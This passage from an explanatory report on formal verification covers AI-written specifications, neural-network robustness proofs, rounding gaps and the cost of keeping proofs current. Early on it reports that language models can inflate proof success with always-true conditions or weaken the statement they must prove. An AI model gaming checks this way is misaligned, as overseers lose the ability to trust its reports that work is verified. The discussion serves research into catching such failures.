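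A high rate of successful proofs is poor evidence that the specifications are good. *Learning-Infused Formal Reasoning* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026) reports an experiment in which language models annotated C programs with formal conditions in a single attempt. Between 83% and 95% of the proofs succeeded, depending on the model. Some annotations described what a function should compute, which rule-based tools typically don't attempt. But a model could also have raised its success rate by writing conditions that are always true, such as "the result equals itself".

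Subtler requirements may be harder for models to produce at all. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (March 2026) describes a failed attempt to get a good liveness or action property from Claude, which instead produced a standard, obvious condition that must hold at all times. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, for example that a company eventually pays every approved invoice. The author warned that the article might be obsolete by June.

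Models sometimes weaken the statement they have to prove, most clearly when they can edit it themselves. Developers can prevent this by not letting the agent edit the specification, but that doesn't stop accidental omissions.

### Ways to check a specification

The usual safeguard is to have an expert read the specification. CLEVER's annotators spent about 25 minutes writing each specification and another 15 reviewing each other's, yet half were still arguably wrong. Each one covered only a single function, and the reviewers had an English description to compare it with. For a payment system, a reviewer would also have to remember everything the company wants and notice what is missing.

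Trying the specification on examples takes little effort and catches many mistakes. Ye and colleagues altered correct results to check whether a specification would reject them. If the task is to remove the third item from the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the specification must accept 1, 2, 4, 5 and reject 1, 2, 4. This kind of test would have exposed the fault in the original payment rule if somebody had included a day with ten payments of 490 among the examples to reject. But anyone who thought of that example would probably have written a better rule in the first place. According to Sosso and colleagues, another team's automated tests flagged 18 of CLEVER's specifications as defective, while their own audit found 80.

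Engineers can also test a specification by mutation, which means deliberately changing the program and running the proof again. If the proof still succeeds after a change that matters, the specification is too weak. For example, each approval is supposed to cover only one payment, so the proof should fail if someone deletes the line that marks an approval as used. If it still succeeds, the formal definition of "approved" omits that condition. Mutation would not reveal the missing rule about payees, though, because the checker contains no code about payees to change.

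Vacuity checks look for conditions that have no effect. A solver can search for a payment that would break the rule, and if none exists, as with the truncated subtraction, the rule is empty. A second useful check is whether at least one program can meet the specification. CLEVER's equivalence test lacked this check. It required a proof that exactly the same programs satisfy both specifications, which is trivially true if no program satisfies either. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring a working program for each specification. But the 500-euro rule would pass both checks, since a payment of 501 euros can break it and a program can satisfy it.

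Another method is to try to prove something that should follow from the specification. The company might expect the daily limit to ensure that no more than 1,000 euros can leave without approval in any 24 hours. The proof fails, and the counterexample is four payments of 490 euros around midnight. If all amounts are positive, the specification does imply a limit of 2,000 euros, because 24 hours normally touch only two calendar days, though they can touch three when the clocks go forward. The company can then decide whether to accept that. But somebody has to think of the consequence first, and people who forgot about payees when they wrote the rule may forget them again.

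Two people or two models can also write specifications independently from the same description and then try to prove them equivalent. If the proof fails, either one of the writers made a mistake or the description is ambiguous, and a person can decide which. In the CLEVER audit, comparing specifications exposed most of the faults, including many that the proofs about programs had missed. The comparison doesn't help when both writers make the same mistake, and in three cases GPT-5.4 or Kimi reproduced the error in the human version. Models trained on much the same text may be less independent than two people.

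None of these methods can find a requirement that never occurred to anyone. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application, and attackers look for those cases.

### Whether machine-written specifications create false confidence

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein warn that machine-written specifications may make developers feel safer than they are. Dodds mentions a cliché in the field that writing the specification uncovers most of a system's bugs, because it makes people think carefully about what they want. If a model writes the specification, the program and the proof, the developers may see only that the checker accepted everything. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* argues that much of the discussion about AI and verification wrongly assumes that formal code can't be sloppy.

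Machine-written formalizations do find bugs, however. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the code of one of the company's developer tools. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, call the result good news, but say that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct. They also say that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models.

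The best reply to Andronick and Klein is that the realistic alternative is usually worse. Most software has no formal specification, and the CLEVER audit shows that people make many mistakes when they write one. A model can draft a specification in minutes and a second model can check it for errors, so people can concentrate on reading it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project in which a human sets the intent and reviews the specifications, while AI agents write all the theories, proofs and code. The project accepts the agents' work only if it passes a proof assistant or a verified checker.

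This reply is convincing for small, clearly described functions, for which models from early 2026 wrote good specifications and found dozens of errors that human reviewers had missed. No comparable evidence exists for whole systems, whose descriptions are often incomplete or contradictory. In the Rust project, Klaus and colleagues still had human engineers design the specifications.

The reply also depends on the right person reading the specification. For the payment rules, that is probably someone in accounts who has dealt with fake invoices and would immediately ask about the payee. That person is unlikely to know Lean, so someone has to translate the formulas back into ordinary language, and that translation can be wrong too.

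## Whether learned components can be specified and verified as deployed

The company needed several attempts to specify its payment rules, but each attempt was a formula about amounts and dates. The neural network that reads amounts from scanned invoices is harder to specify. Proving that it reads correctly would require a formula that takes the brightness of every pixel in the scan and gives 490 exactly when the invoice is for 490 euros.

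It is also hard to specify what a self-driving car should recognize as a pedestrian. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, each between 0 and 255, and the specification would have to be a condition on those numbers. The condition must hold for a child in a raincoat and a man half hidden behind a van, but not for a statue or a poster. If somebody wrote such a condition and a computer could evaluate it, the condition would itself be a pedestrian detector, and the car could use it instead of the network.

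We could define a picture of a pedestrian indirectly, as one that this camera would produce from some street scene with a person in it. That definition requires a mathematical description of "street scene" and "person", which is the kind of world model that Dickson thinks nobody can build.

In practice, developers specify the task with examples. People label thousands of pictures, and the network learns from them. The labels cover only the pictures in the collection, and some are wrong. So engineers who verify such a network prove some property other than that it labels pictures correctly.

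### What engineers prove instead

The usual choice is local robustness. Let **x**₀ be a picture, *c* the label the network gives it, and *f<sub>j</sub>*(**x**) the network's score for label *j*. The claim is:

*For every picture **x**, if |x<sub>i</sub> − x₀<sub>i</sub>| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, then f<sub>c</sub>(**x**) ≥ f<sub>j</sub>(**x**) for every label j.*

A common choice of ε is 2/255, which lets each colour value change by at most two of its 255 steps. People can't see such a change, but an attacker can often choose one that makes an ordinary network give a different label. A robustness proof shows that no change within this limit can alter the network's label for one particular picture.

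The formula doesn't require *c* to be the right label, so a network that answers "pedestrian" to every picture counts as perfectly robust. In the invoice example, a proof might show that faint specks on the scan can't change the network's reading from 490 to 4,900. If the network already misreads the clean scan as 4,900, the same kind of proof can show that faint specks won't change that wrong reading.

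Many harmless changes also fall outside the formula. If the scanner shifts the page by one pixel, a dot at the edge of a letter can go from black to white, changing its value by 255 steps. Some researchers therefore describe the change in physical terms. One set of networks in the 2026 neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, recognises indoor objects while the camera moves. Ladner and colleagues report that the proofs cover movements such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, or a turn of 0.00025 degrees.

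Other researchers use a second network to generate the pictures. In a benchmark about steering an aircraft along a taxiway, the generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The controller steers using the generated picture. A proof then covers every picture the generator can make from a given range of these four inputs, which is a more useful set than pictures with slightly altered pixels. Researchers have to measure whether the generator can produce what a real camera would capture on a wet taxiway at dusk.

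Engineers can also leave recognition unspecified and write a specification for the whole system. For a car, the rule might be that it keeps a minimum distance from every object, which can be stated in terms of positions and speeds. For the invoices, the company could require the amount the network reads to equal the amount in the purchase order, and send every mismatch to a person. This works because the company has a second, exact record of what it owes. A car has no such record of the pedestrians in front of it, so a proof of safe distance depends on an assumption about how often, and in what conditions, the detector misses one.

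### Proving a property of a small network

Where a precise property exists, the remaining difficulty is computation. Most of the networks that people verify are built from a unit called ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with one input *x* between 0 and 1 and two such units:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x* − 0.5), *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂.

Suppose we want to prove that *y* is never more than 0.5. The simplest method bounds each unit separately. *h*₁ lies between 0 and 1, and *h*₂ lies between 0 and 0.5, so *y* lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim. The upper bound combines *h*₁ = 1, which requires *x* = 1, with *h*₂ = 0, which requires *x* to be at most 0.5.

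The remedy is to split the problem at *x* = 0.5, where *h*₂ switches on:

- If *x* is at most 0.5, then *h*₂ = 0 and *y* = *x*, which is at most 0.5.
- If *x* is at least 0.5, then *y* = *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5.

Within each part the network is a linear function, which is easy to bound, and the claim holds in both.

Good tools often avoid the split. ReLU never outputs less than its input, so *h*₂ ≥ *x* − 0.5, which gives *y* ≤ *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5 for every *x* at once. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, carries linear bounds like this through the whole network and splits only when those bounds are too loose.

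Large networks are hard to verify because of splitting. Each unit is either on or off, so *n* units have up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, and the network can be a different linear function in each. All the combinations can occur, for example when each unit has its own input between −1 and 1 and can therefore be switched on or off independently. In practice, a tool doesn't need to split on units that stay on or stay off for all the inputs in question, as *h*₁ does here, and it can discard many combinations together when a bound rules them out.

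No known method avoids exponential work for every network, because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. If *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*) computes "*a* or *b* or *c*", since it is 1 when at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. For *x* between 0 and 1, ReLU(*x*) − 2·ReLU(*x* − 0.5) is 0 only at the two ends, so requiring it to be 0 forces *x* to be 0 or 1. These functions can be combined into a network that can reach a given output only if a puzzle has a solution, and no known method solves all such puzzles quickly. The competition includes 100 networks that encode such puzzles, half of them solvable, to test whether the verifiers give correct answers.

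### ACAS Xu, the historical test case

For nearly ten years, researchers have tested verification tools on networks for ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that could prove properties of these networks.

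Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It has five outputs, one for each advisory, such as "clear of conflict" or "turn left". Because the inputs are physical quantities, an engineer can write a sensible specification. For example, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

With 300 ReLU units, each network has up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations of active and inactive units, a number with 91 digits. Early proof attempts took between a few seconds and several days, and some never finished. The standard set has 186 claims, because four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per claim. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, so about a quarter of the claims are false.

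All these claims concern a single piece of advice. In a real encounter, each piece of advice changes the aircraft's course, which changes the network's next input. Sasaki and co-authors, reporting on a related competition in 2026, call a system with such feedback "closed-loop" and explain that VNN-COMP deals with open-loop properties of the network alone. Proving that two aircraft never collide also requires a model of how they fly and how quickly the pilots or autopilots respond.

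One set of VNN-COMP problems does build such a model into the network. For nine control tasks, a small network serves as a safety certificate, much as the function *V* did for the cold store, and the tool must prove that the certificate's conditions hold in every state within given limits. Three tools settled all 12 claims, proving six and refuting six. This is direct evidence that Ammann's plan to use neural networks as certificates can work. But the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the systems have two to six variables, whereas a power grid has many thousands.

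### How large the networks can be

α,β-CROWN's results on five sets of problems from 2026 show how size affects the outcome. "Refuted" means that the tool found a counterexample.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
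| Larger image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its number of parameters. The image generators include the largest networks in the table, but only five inputs vary, so the tool can divide their range into small pieces. The image classifiers have thousands of inputs, and the tool left many claims about them unsettled. Time limits also matter. The tool had 100 seconds on a single graphics processor for each CIFAR-100 claim.

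The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters. The 18 claims about it cover changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. It was also the largest network a year earlier, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and the claims date from 2022. The tools have improved since then, but the competition hasn't included a larger network.

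AI may reduce the work of building a verifier, as it reduces the work of writing proofs. Two people at Stony Brook University, one of whom had spent years writing verifiers by hand, used Claude Code to build Vibecheck in two months. It was the runner-up in 2026, with 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344. But it still has to handle the same exponential number of cases.

Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose, but it then makes more mistakes. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six classifiers with recent methods and tested each on 10,000 pictures. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, his best network for pixel changes of 2/255 labelled 83.5% of pictures correctly. Its certified accuracy, the share of pictures that it labelled correctly and for which a verification tool also proved it robust, was 66.0%. For changes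 of 8/255, a network of the same design labelled 57.2% correctly, with a certified accuracy of 35.5%. Ordinary networks label well over 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. A carmaker would give up a great deal of everyday accuracy for protection against small pixel changes, which would be a bad exchange for most drivers.

Even these proofs are difficult for the tools. Across the six networks, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 attempts within 1,000 seconds each, and for one network it failed on 14% of the pictures. Kaulen thinks verification is becoming a major bottleneck for this kind of training, since a guarantee has little practical value if establishing it takes too much computing.

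### Language models

In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues compare the competition's networks with language models, which can have hundreds of billions of parameters. A model with 200 billion parameters has about 1,450 times as many as VGGNet-16. The competition includes two transformers that classify images, but they have at most 76,000 parameters and three layers. Their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier, and the networks label only about 60% of images correctly.

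Faster verification tools wouldn't settle what to prove. Dolcetti and colleagues suggest that a text-generating model could count as robust if similar inputs lead to similar outputs. But "pay this invoice" and "don't pay this invoice" differ by one word and call for opposite responses. A useful specification would have to define similar meaning, which is about as hard as defining a pedestrian.

The competition's sentence benchmark, safeNLP, shows how researchers work around this. One of its two tasks is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer honestly. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the sentence from those numbers. To write a specification, the researchers create many versions of a sentence, including some with spelling mistakes and some rewritten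 by another language model. They convert all the versions into numbers and find the smallest box that contains them. The specification requires the small network to give the right answer for every point in the box.

Such a proof covers infinitely many points, but it does not cover the language model that produced the numbers. A user might phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box. The box might also contain sentences with a different meaning, for which the verified answer would be wrong. Only tests on real sentences can show how often either happens. Verified networks like this one have been proposed as filters in front of larger models. That seems realistic because the filter is small, but it would be misleading to call the chatbot behind it verified.

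### The network that actually runs

Even for a small network with a clear property, the usual proof is about exact numbers, while the computer that runs the network rounds after each operation. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 rounds back to 2<sup>53</sup>. As a result,

(2<sup>53</sup> + 1) − 2<sup>53</sup> = 0, but (2<sup>53</sup> − 2<sup>53</sup>) + 1 = 1.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. A neural network computes many sums, and the software chooses the order for speed. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the computer handles together. It can even vary from one run to the next when a graphics processor divides the work among many parallel units.

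Szász and colleagues showed in 2025 how badly differences in computer arithmetic can undermine a proof. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a few units that detect how the computer does its arithmetic. One of these units computes 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>53</sup>, which gives 0 in 64-bit arithmetic and 1 in anything more precise. The same calculation with 2<sup>24</sup> distinguishes 32-bit from 64-bit arithmetic. Depending on the result, the network either works normally or gives wrong answers.

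One network labelled 98.11% of test pictures correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another network's accuracy depended on the order in which numbers were added. On the same graphics processor, with the same software, it scored 0.11% on pictures given one at a time and 98.11% on pictures given in groups of ten.

They then gave the altered networks to eight well-known verifiers, in ten configurations. A reliable verifier should have refused to certify any picture, because these networks can fail on nearly all of them. All ten configurations missed the fault when the network reacted to a precision other than the verifier's own. All ten also missed the hardest order-dependent network, which adds 512 ones, then 2<sup>53</sup>, then −2<sup>53</sup>, for a sum of 512. If the software instead starts with 2<sup>53</sup> and adds the ones before −2<sup>53</sup>, rounding discards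 each 1 and the sum is 0, which triggers the fault. None of the eight environments they tested used such an order, so for this network the danger remains theoretical.

These networks were sabotaged on purpose. In other networks, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter mainly when two labels have almost the same score, but they can still cause failures. In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found pictures that an existing network misclassified when it ran, although a verifier had proved that it wouldn't. Szász and colleagues also cite a 2025 study that produced misclassified inputs just by changing the order of operations. For a company that trains its own invoice reader, the risk is probably small compared with ordinary misreadings, but a company that downloads a network and its robustness proof from a stranger has more reason to worry.

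Compression causes a larger gap. Developers often quantize a network, storing its parameters with fewer digits to save memory and time. Suppose this changes the small network from *h*₁ − *h*₂ to *h*₁ − 0.9·*h*₂. At *x* = 1 the output is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, so the theorem that *y* never exceeds 0.5 is false for the compressed version. The developer has to verify the network again after compressing it, just as after retraining. This is possible, and the competition includes traffic-sign networks whose parameters are mostly +1 or −1.

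Rounding makes some counterexamples hard for the competition's organisers to judge. If a tool gives an input for which it claims *y* exceeds 0.5, and a computer calculates *y* as 0.50000001, it isn't clear whether the tool is right. Earlier competitions accepted small violations of a claim's conditions, so one tool could correctly prove a claim while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026 the organisers checked every counterexample on fixed software, required inputs to meet the conditions exactly, and put counterexamples whose output was off by no more than 0.0001 in a separate category. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdicts repeatable, but that borderline verdicts still depend on the software.

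Leaving a margin helps. If the company needs *y* to stay below 0.6 and has proved that the exact value is at most 0.5, rounding errors smaller than 0.1 do no harm. Numerical analysis provides a bound on the error when a computer adds *n* numbers, whatever the order. To a close approximation, it is

(*n* − 1) · *u* · (|*a*₁| + … + |*a<sub>n</sub>*|),

where *u* is the largest relative error in one rounding, 2<sup>−53</sup> for 64-bit arithmetic. For the sum of 512 ones, 2<sup>53</sup> and −2<sup>53</sup>, the bound is about 1,026. The exact answer is 512, so a verifier that allowed for this much error would have to consider the result 0, and it would find the fault. The price is that the allowance grows from layer to layer, and in a deep network it may become too wide to prove anything. It also has to match the precision of the hardware, and some chips use lower precision for part of a calculation.

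Szász and colleagues don't offer a verifier that is sound for deployed networks, and they expect that such a verifier would need strong assumptions about the environment. If the computer always adds in the same known order, a tool can follow that order and obtain correct bounds. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and has predictable rounding errors. Both are realistic for a dedicated computer in an aircraft but much harder to arrange in a data centre, where operators change hardware and batch sizes to serve more users.

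The proof also covers only what happens after the numbers reach the network. Dolcetti and colleagues point out that verification rarely covers data preparation. If the invoice software shrinks each scan before the network reads it, a fault in that step can remove a decimal point, and verifying the network won't detect the error.

### What aviation regulators accept

Aviation has strict rules for safety-critical software and good reasons to want learned components, so its regulators have had to decide what evidence is sufficient to certify them. In conventional certification, engineers trace each piece of code to a written requirement, but they can't do this for the individual parameters of a neural network.

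The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with an approach it calls learning assurance. The developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the training data represent them, documents the training, and tests the result on data the network hasn't seen. The developer must also check the network again after converting it for the aircraft's computer, which addresses part of the gap that Szász and colleagues exploited. EASA's 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and in November 2025 the agency began consulting on rules based on this approach. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which starts with networks whose training ends before they enter service.

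This approach doesn't require a proof that a network recognises anything. EASA treats formal methods as one way to produce some of the evidence, particularly about how stable a network's outputs are. In 2023 it published a report on the subject with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace.

Collins has also contributed a realistic example to VNN-COMP. The networks in this example use sensor readings over time to estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last, so that an airline can schedule maintenance. Engineers know enough about wear to state several properties precisely. If up to 16 of the readings change by a given percentage, the estimate must stay close to its original value. If readings shift in a direction that indicates more wear, the estimate must not rise. If the readings are within certain ranges, the estimate must also be within a certain range.

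Seven tools settled all 62 of these claims in 2026, proving 45 and refuting 17. The refutations may be more useful to the engineers, because each identifies readings for which the network behaves in a way they had ruled out, and ordinary tests could easily have missed those readings. The proofs don't show that the estimates are accurate, so the manufacturer still has to check them against parts that actually wore out.

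The method suits a component with a few hundred measured inputs, a fixed set of parameters and known operating conditions. A language model that handles invoices has none of these, so the strongest available proofs are about the software around it, such as the payment checker or a runtime monitor.

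## Whether proofs can be kept current as systems change

The theorem about the payment checker applies to one version of the program. The company will change the program when it adds a currency, tidies the code or installs new tools, and each time it has to check the proof against the new version. The guarantee carries over if the check succeeds; otherwise, someone has to find out why it failed and repair the code or the proof.

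### How a valid proof breaks

Suppose a programmer tidies the checker by moving the test *amount ≤ 500* into a helper function called *isSmall*. The program behaves as before, but its proof, written in Lean, fails. The proof replaces the checker's name with its definition and then uses the comparison with 500. That definition now contains a call to *isSmall* instead of the comparison, so Lean stops with an error. To repair the proof, the programmer tells Lean to expand *isSmall* too.

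Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often proofs still work after a program is rewritten without changing its behaviour. They automatically rewrote 185 small programs from the VERINA benchmark, used Lean to confirm that each of the 458 new versions was equivalent to its original, and re-checked the old proofs unchanged. When the rewrite moved code into a helper function, only 4.3% of the human-written proofs still passed, compared with 13% to 27% of those by three specialised AI provers. When it swapped the two sides of an addition or turned an if-statement around, about 44% of the human-written proofs still passed.

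The human-written proofs covered 46 very simple programs, typically one line long. People wrote them to check the benchmark and had no reason to make them last, so proofs in a maintained project would probably do better. But no style of proof kept working after every change. Proofs that explicitly state the function's body still worked after the move to a helper in all six tasks where they occurred, but failed in all three where the body changed.

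A proof can also fail because the program is now wrong. Suppose the company starts paying British suppliers and nobody adds a currency conversion. The checker compares a payment of 450 pounds with the limit of 500 and allows it, although it is worth about 520 euros. The proof fails at the step that requires the amount in euros to be at most 500, which gives the company the kind of warning it paid for.

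If the company lowers its limit to 300 euros, the specification changes and the existing program no longer meets it. Adding the daily limit takes more work, because the proof must also show that the running total is correct after every payment and that every part of the program keeps it correct.

Upgrades to proof tools and libraries can break proofs even when the code and the specification stay the same. A new version of a Lean library may rename a lemma the proof relies on, and a new prover may search for proofs differently. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes code for moving data in memory that Ochem had proved correct in SPARK seven years earlier. The code was still correct, but the latest prover could not prove it. Ochem is the chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools.

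If the prover returns a counterexample, the company can run the program on it and see whether money leaves the account. If the prover finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, the company can try the previous version of the prover on the new code. If that version finds a proof, the theorem is true and the upgrade caused the failure. A failed proof of correct code never lets a bad program through, but a team with a deadline may release the program without a proof, and after enough false alarms it may stop investigating failed proofs.

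### What changes cost seL4 and s2n

The first proof of the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and other seL4 developers describe three early changes and the effort they required.

| Change | Size | Work to verify again |
|---|---|---|
| A system call that combines several existing ones | One day to design and write | Less than a person-week |
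| Interrupts, memory page tables and address spaces | 12% of the prototype changed, 37% added | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use reply capabilities | Less than 5% of the code | About one person-year |

A capability is a token that gives a program the right to use something. The proof relied on facts about when the kernel could create and delete capabilities. The kernel created the new capabilities during a message and deleted them after one use, which made some of those facts false. The team had to find replacement facts and prove that the whole kernel preserved them. The work of updating a proof therefore depends more on how much of the proof relies on what changed than on how many lines changed. Klein and colleagues also say that verification saved them from having to fix implementation bugs in the verified code afterwards.

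Proofs were much easier to keep current for Amazon's s2n library, which implements TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. *Continuous Formal Verification of Amazon s2n* (Chudnov and colleagues, 2018) describes how engineers from Galois and AWS proved parts of the library correct and set up the proofs to rerun whenever the code changed, with little or no work from the developers.

The tool follows every path through a compiled function and turns the result into a formula. It turns the specification into another formula and uses a solver to check whether the two can ever give different answers. The proof contains very little about how the function works internally, so a programmer can rewrite the function's body and the tool will build a new formula. Someone has to edit the proof only when the function's interface changes, for example when the function gains an argument.

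The method used for s2n suits cryptography because the standards rarely change and the loops have known limits. seL4's theorem, by contrast, covers a whole kernel, and people had to supply the facts about its shared data. s2n shows that a proof can keep up with software under active development if it depends only on the parts that seldom change. Eleven of the practitioners interviewed by Brugger and colleagues re-run their checks automatically and find this very useful, although some prefer to verify code that hardly changes.

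### Correct programs that fail after a reshuffle

Automatic re-checking works only if the SMT solver returns the same result for logically equivalent inputs. The order in which a verification tool passes facts about a program to the solver makes no logical difference, but it affects what the solver tries first. If some facts begin with "for every", the solver can derive consequences from them endlessly, so after a bad start it may run out of time. Renaming a variable or moving a function can be enough to cause this.

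Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023), in *Mariposa*, measured the problem on 17,043 queries from six completed verification projects. They altered each query in three ways that preserve its meaning: shuffling the facts, renaming the symbols and changing the solver's random seed. They made 60 variants of each query with each method and gave the solver 60 seconds per variant. Broadly, they called a query unstable if the solver succeeded on at least 5% but fewer than 95% of its variants. With the latest version of the Z3 solver, 2.6% of the queries were unstable.

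The worst project had 5.0%, or 103 of its 2,054 queries. It was a Dafny version of Komodo, a program that isolates other programs from each other, whose developers had called instability "the most frustrating recurring problem". To see why 5% is a lot, suppose for illustration that a new release gives each of the 103 queries an independent 1% chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is

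1 − 0.99<sup>103</sup> ≈ 64%.

Almost two in three releases would then need a repair even if the code was correct. The rate may have been higher during development, because the researchers studied finished projects whose developers had already fixed the worst cases.

Upgrading the solver often made queries less stable. Between the June 2019 and May 2020 versions of Z3, 285 stable queries became unstable. Zhou and colleagues searched the 1,453 edits between the two versions and traced 192 of these queries to just two edits, one of which added eight lines and removed two. Both edits changed how Z3 orders the parts of "or" statements, and Z3's developers have since fixed the problem.

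This supports the conjecture by Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, that instability often comes from fixable engineering problems. *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, by Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, also supports it, finding that irrelevant facts account for 78% of the instability in existing sets of queries. For example, a query about the 500-euro limit might include all of the verification tool's facts about date formats. The researchers' own tool, SHAKE, filters out such facts.

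Some projects have almost eliminated instability. In the Mariposa study, only 4 of 1,755 queries from a verified compiler for web programs were unstable. The compiler's developers had put a lot of manual work into keeping their queries simple. Newer tools can help too. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) reports no unstable queries among 363 in one project that used Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, and 5 among 1,472 in another.

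But solver instability persists. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, tested 60,000 reshuffled queries on Z3 and another solver, cvc5. Between 0% and 9% of the randomly chosen queries were unstable, depending on the solver and the source of the queries. The share rose to as much as 29% among queries chosen because at least one solver had run out of time on them. These figures aren't comparable with Mariposa's 2.6%, because Evans and colleagues used different kinds of queries and also counted a query as unstable when its solving time varied widely. For ambitious projects, the more important finding is that harder queries tend to be less stable.

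They also found queries that took nearly 16 minutes in their original order and almost no time in a better one, which suggests trying several orders. The reordered queries are equivalent, so a single success proves the claim. If the solver succeeds on half of them, five independent tries have a 97% chance of at least one success. The proof may fail again at the next release, though, so the developer may still want to fix the cause of the failure. In *Cazamariposas*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues describe a tool that diagnoses individual failures of this kind and suggests repairs.

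### A year of repairs

A simple estimate of the yearly cost is

*releases per year × share of releases that break a proof × days per repair.*

As an illustration, if a company makes 50 releases a year, 10% of them require a proof repair, and each repair takes five days, repairs would take 25 working days a year. At 400 euros a day, the company would pay 10,000 euros a year instead of the 2,000 assumed in the break-even case for the checker's proof, so the proof would no longer pay for itself. If an AI agent did the repairs and a person needed only half a day to review each one, the staff time would fall to two and a half days a year.

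A few repairs can take far longer than the average. seL4's largest change took 330 to 440 days to verify again, assuming 220 working days a year. That equals 13 to 18 years of ordinary repairs in this example. A company that still expects major changes to its software should budget for them separately.

### Networks after retraining

An ordinary software update usually changes a few functions, and much of the old proof is about the functions that stay the same. Retraining a neural network can change every weight. If the company retrains its invoice reader to handle handwriting better, it has to recalculate every bound in the old robustness proof. The payment theorem still holds after retraining because it assumes nothing about the agent behind the checker.

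The way the old proof divided the problem into cases may still be useful. Take the small network *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ again, where *h*₁ = ReLU(*x*), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x* − 0.5) and *x* lies between 0 and 1. The simple method's bounds were too loose until it split the problem at *x* = 0.5. Suppose the claim is that *y* never exceeds 0.6, and retraining changes the network to *y* = 1.02·*h*₁ − 0.97·*h*₂. The verifier can go straight to the two cases:

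- If *x* is at most 0.5, then *y* = 1.02*x*, which is at most 0.51.
- If *x* is at least 0.5, then *y* = 0.05*x* + 0.485, which is at most 0.535.

The claim still holds, and the verifier didn't have to repeat the failed attempt on the whole problem. It recalculated both bounds, so it didn't have to rely on the old proof being correct. The two cases also cover every input whatever the weights are, so a badly chosen split can waste time but can't produce a false theorem.

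Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, built a tool called IVAN that records the splits from the original proof, drops those that helped little and starts the new proof from the rest. In their worked example, a fresh proof of the updated network takes nine bound calculations, and IVAN takes three.

The tests of IVAN mainly used networks with rounded weights. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verifying the changed network from scratch for image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The largest speed-up in a single case was 43 times. Across the image classifiers, speed-ups ranged from 1.9 to 4.4 times with 16-bit weights and from 1.3 to 2.0 times with 8-bit weights, where rounding alters the weights more.

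To find the limits, the researchers changed every weight at random by up to a fixed percentage:

| Change to each weight | IVAN's speed compared with starting afresh, across five networks |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast |
| 5% | 0.6 to 1.6 times as fast |
| 10% | 0.6 to 1.05 times as fast, and slower for four of the five |

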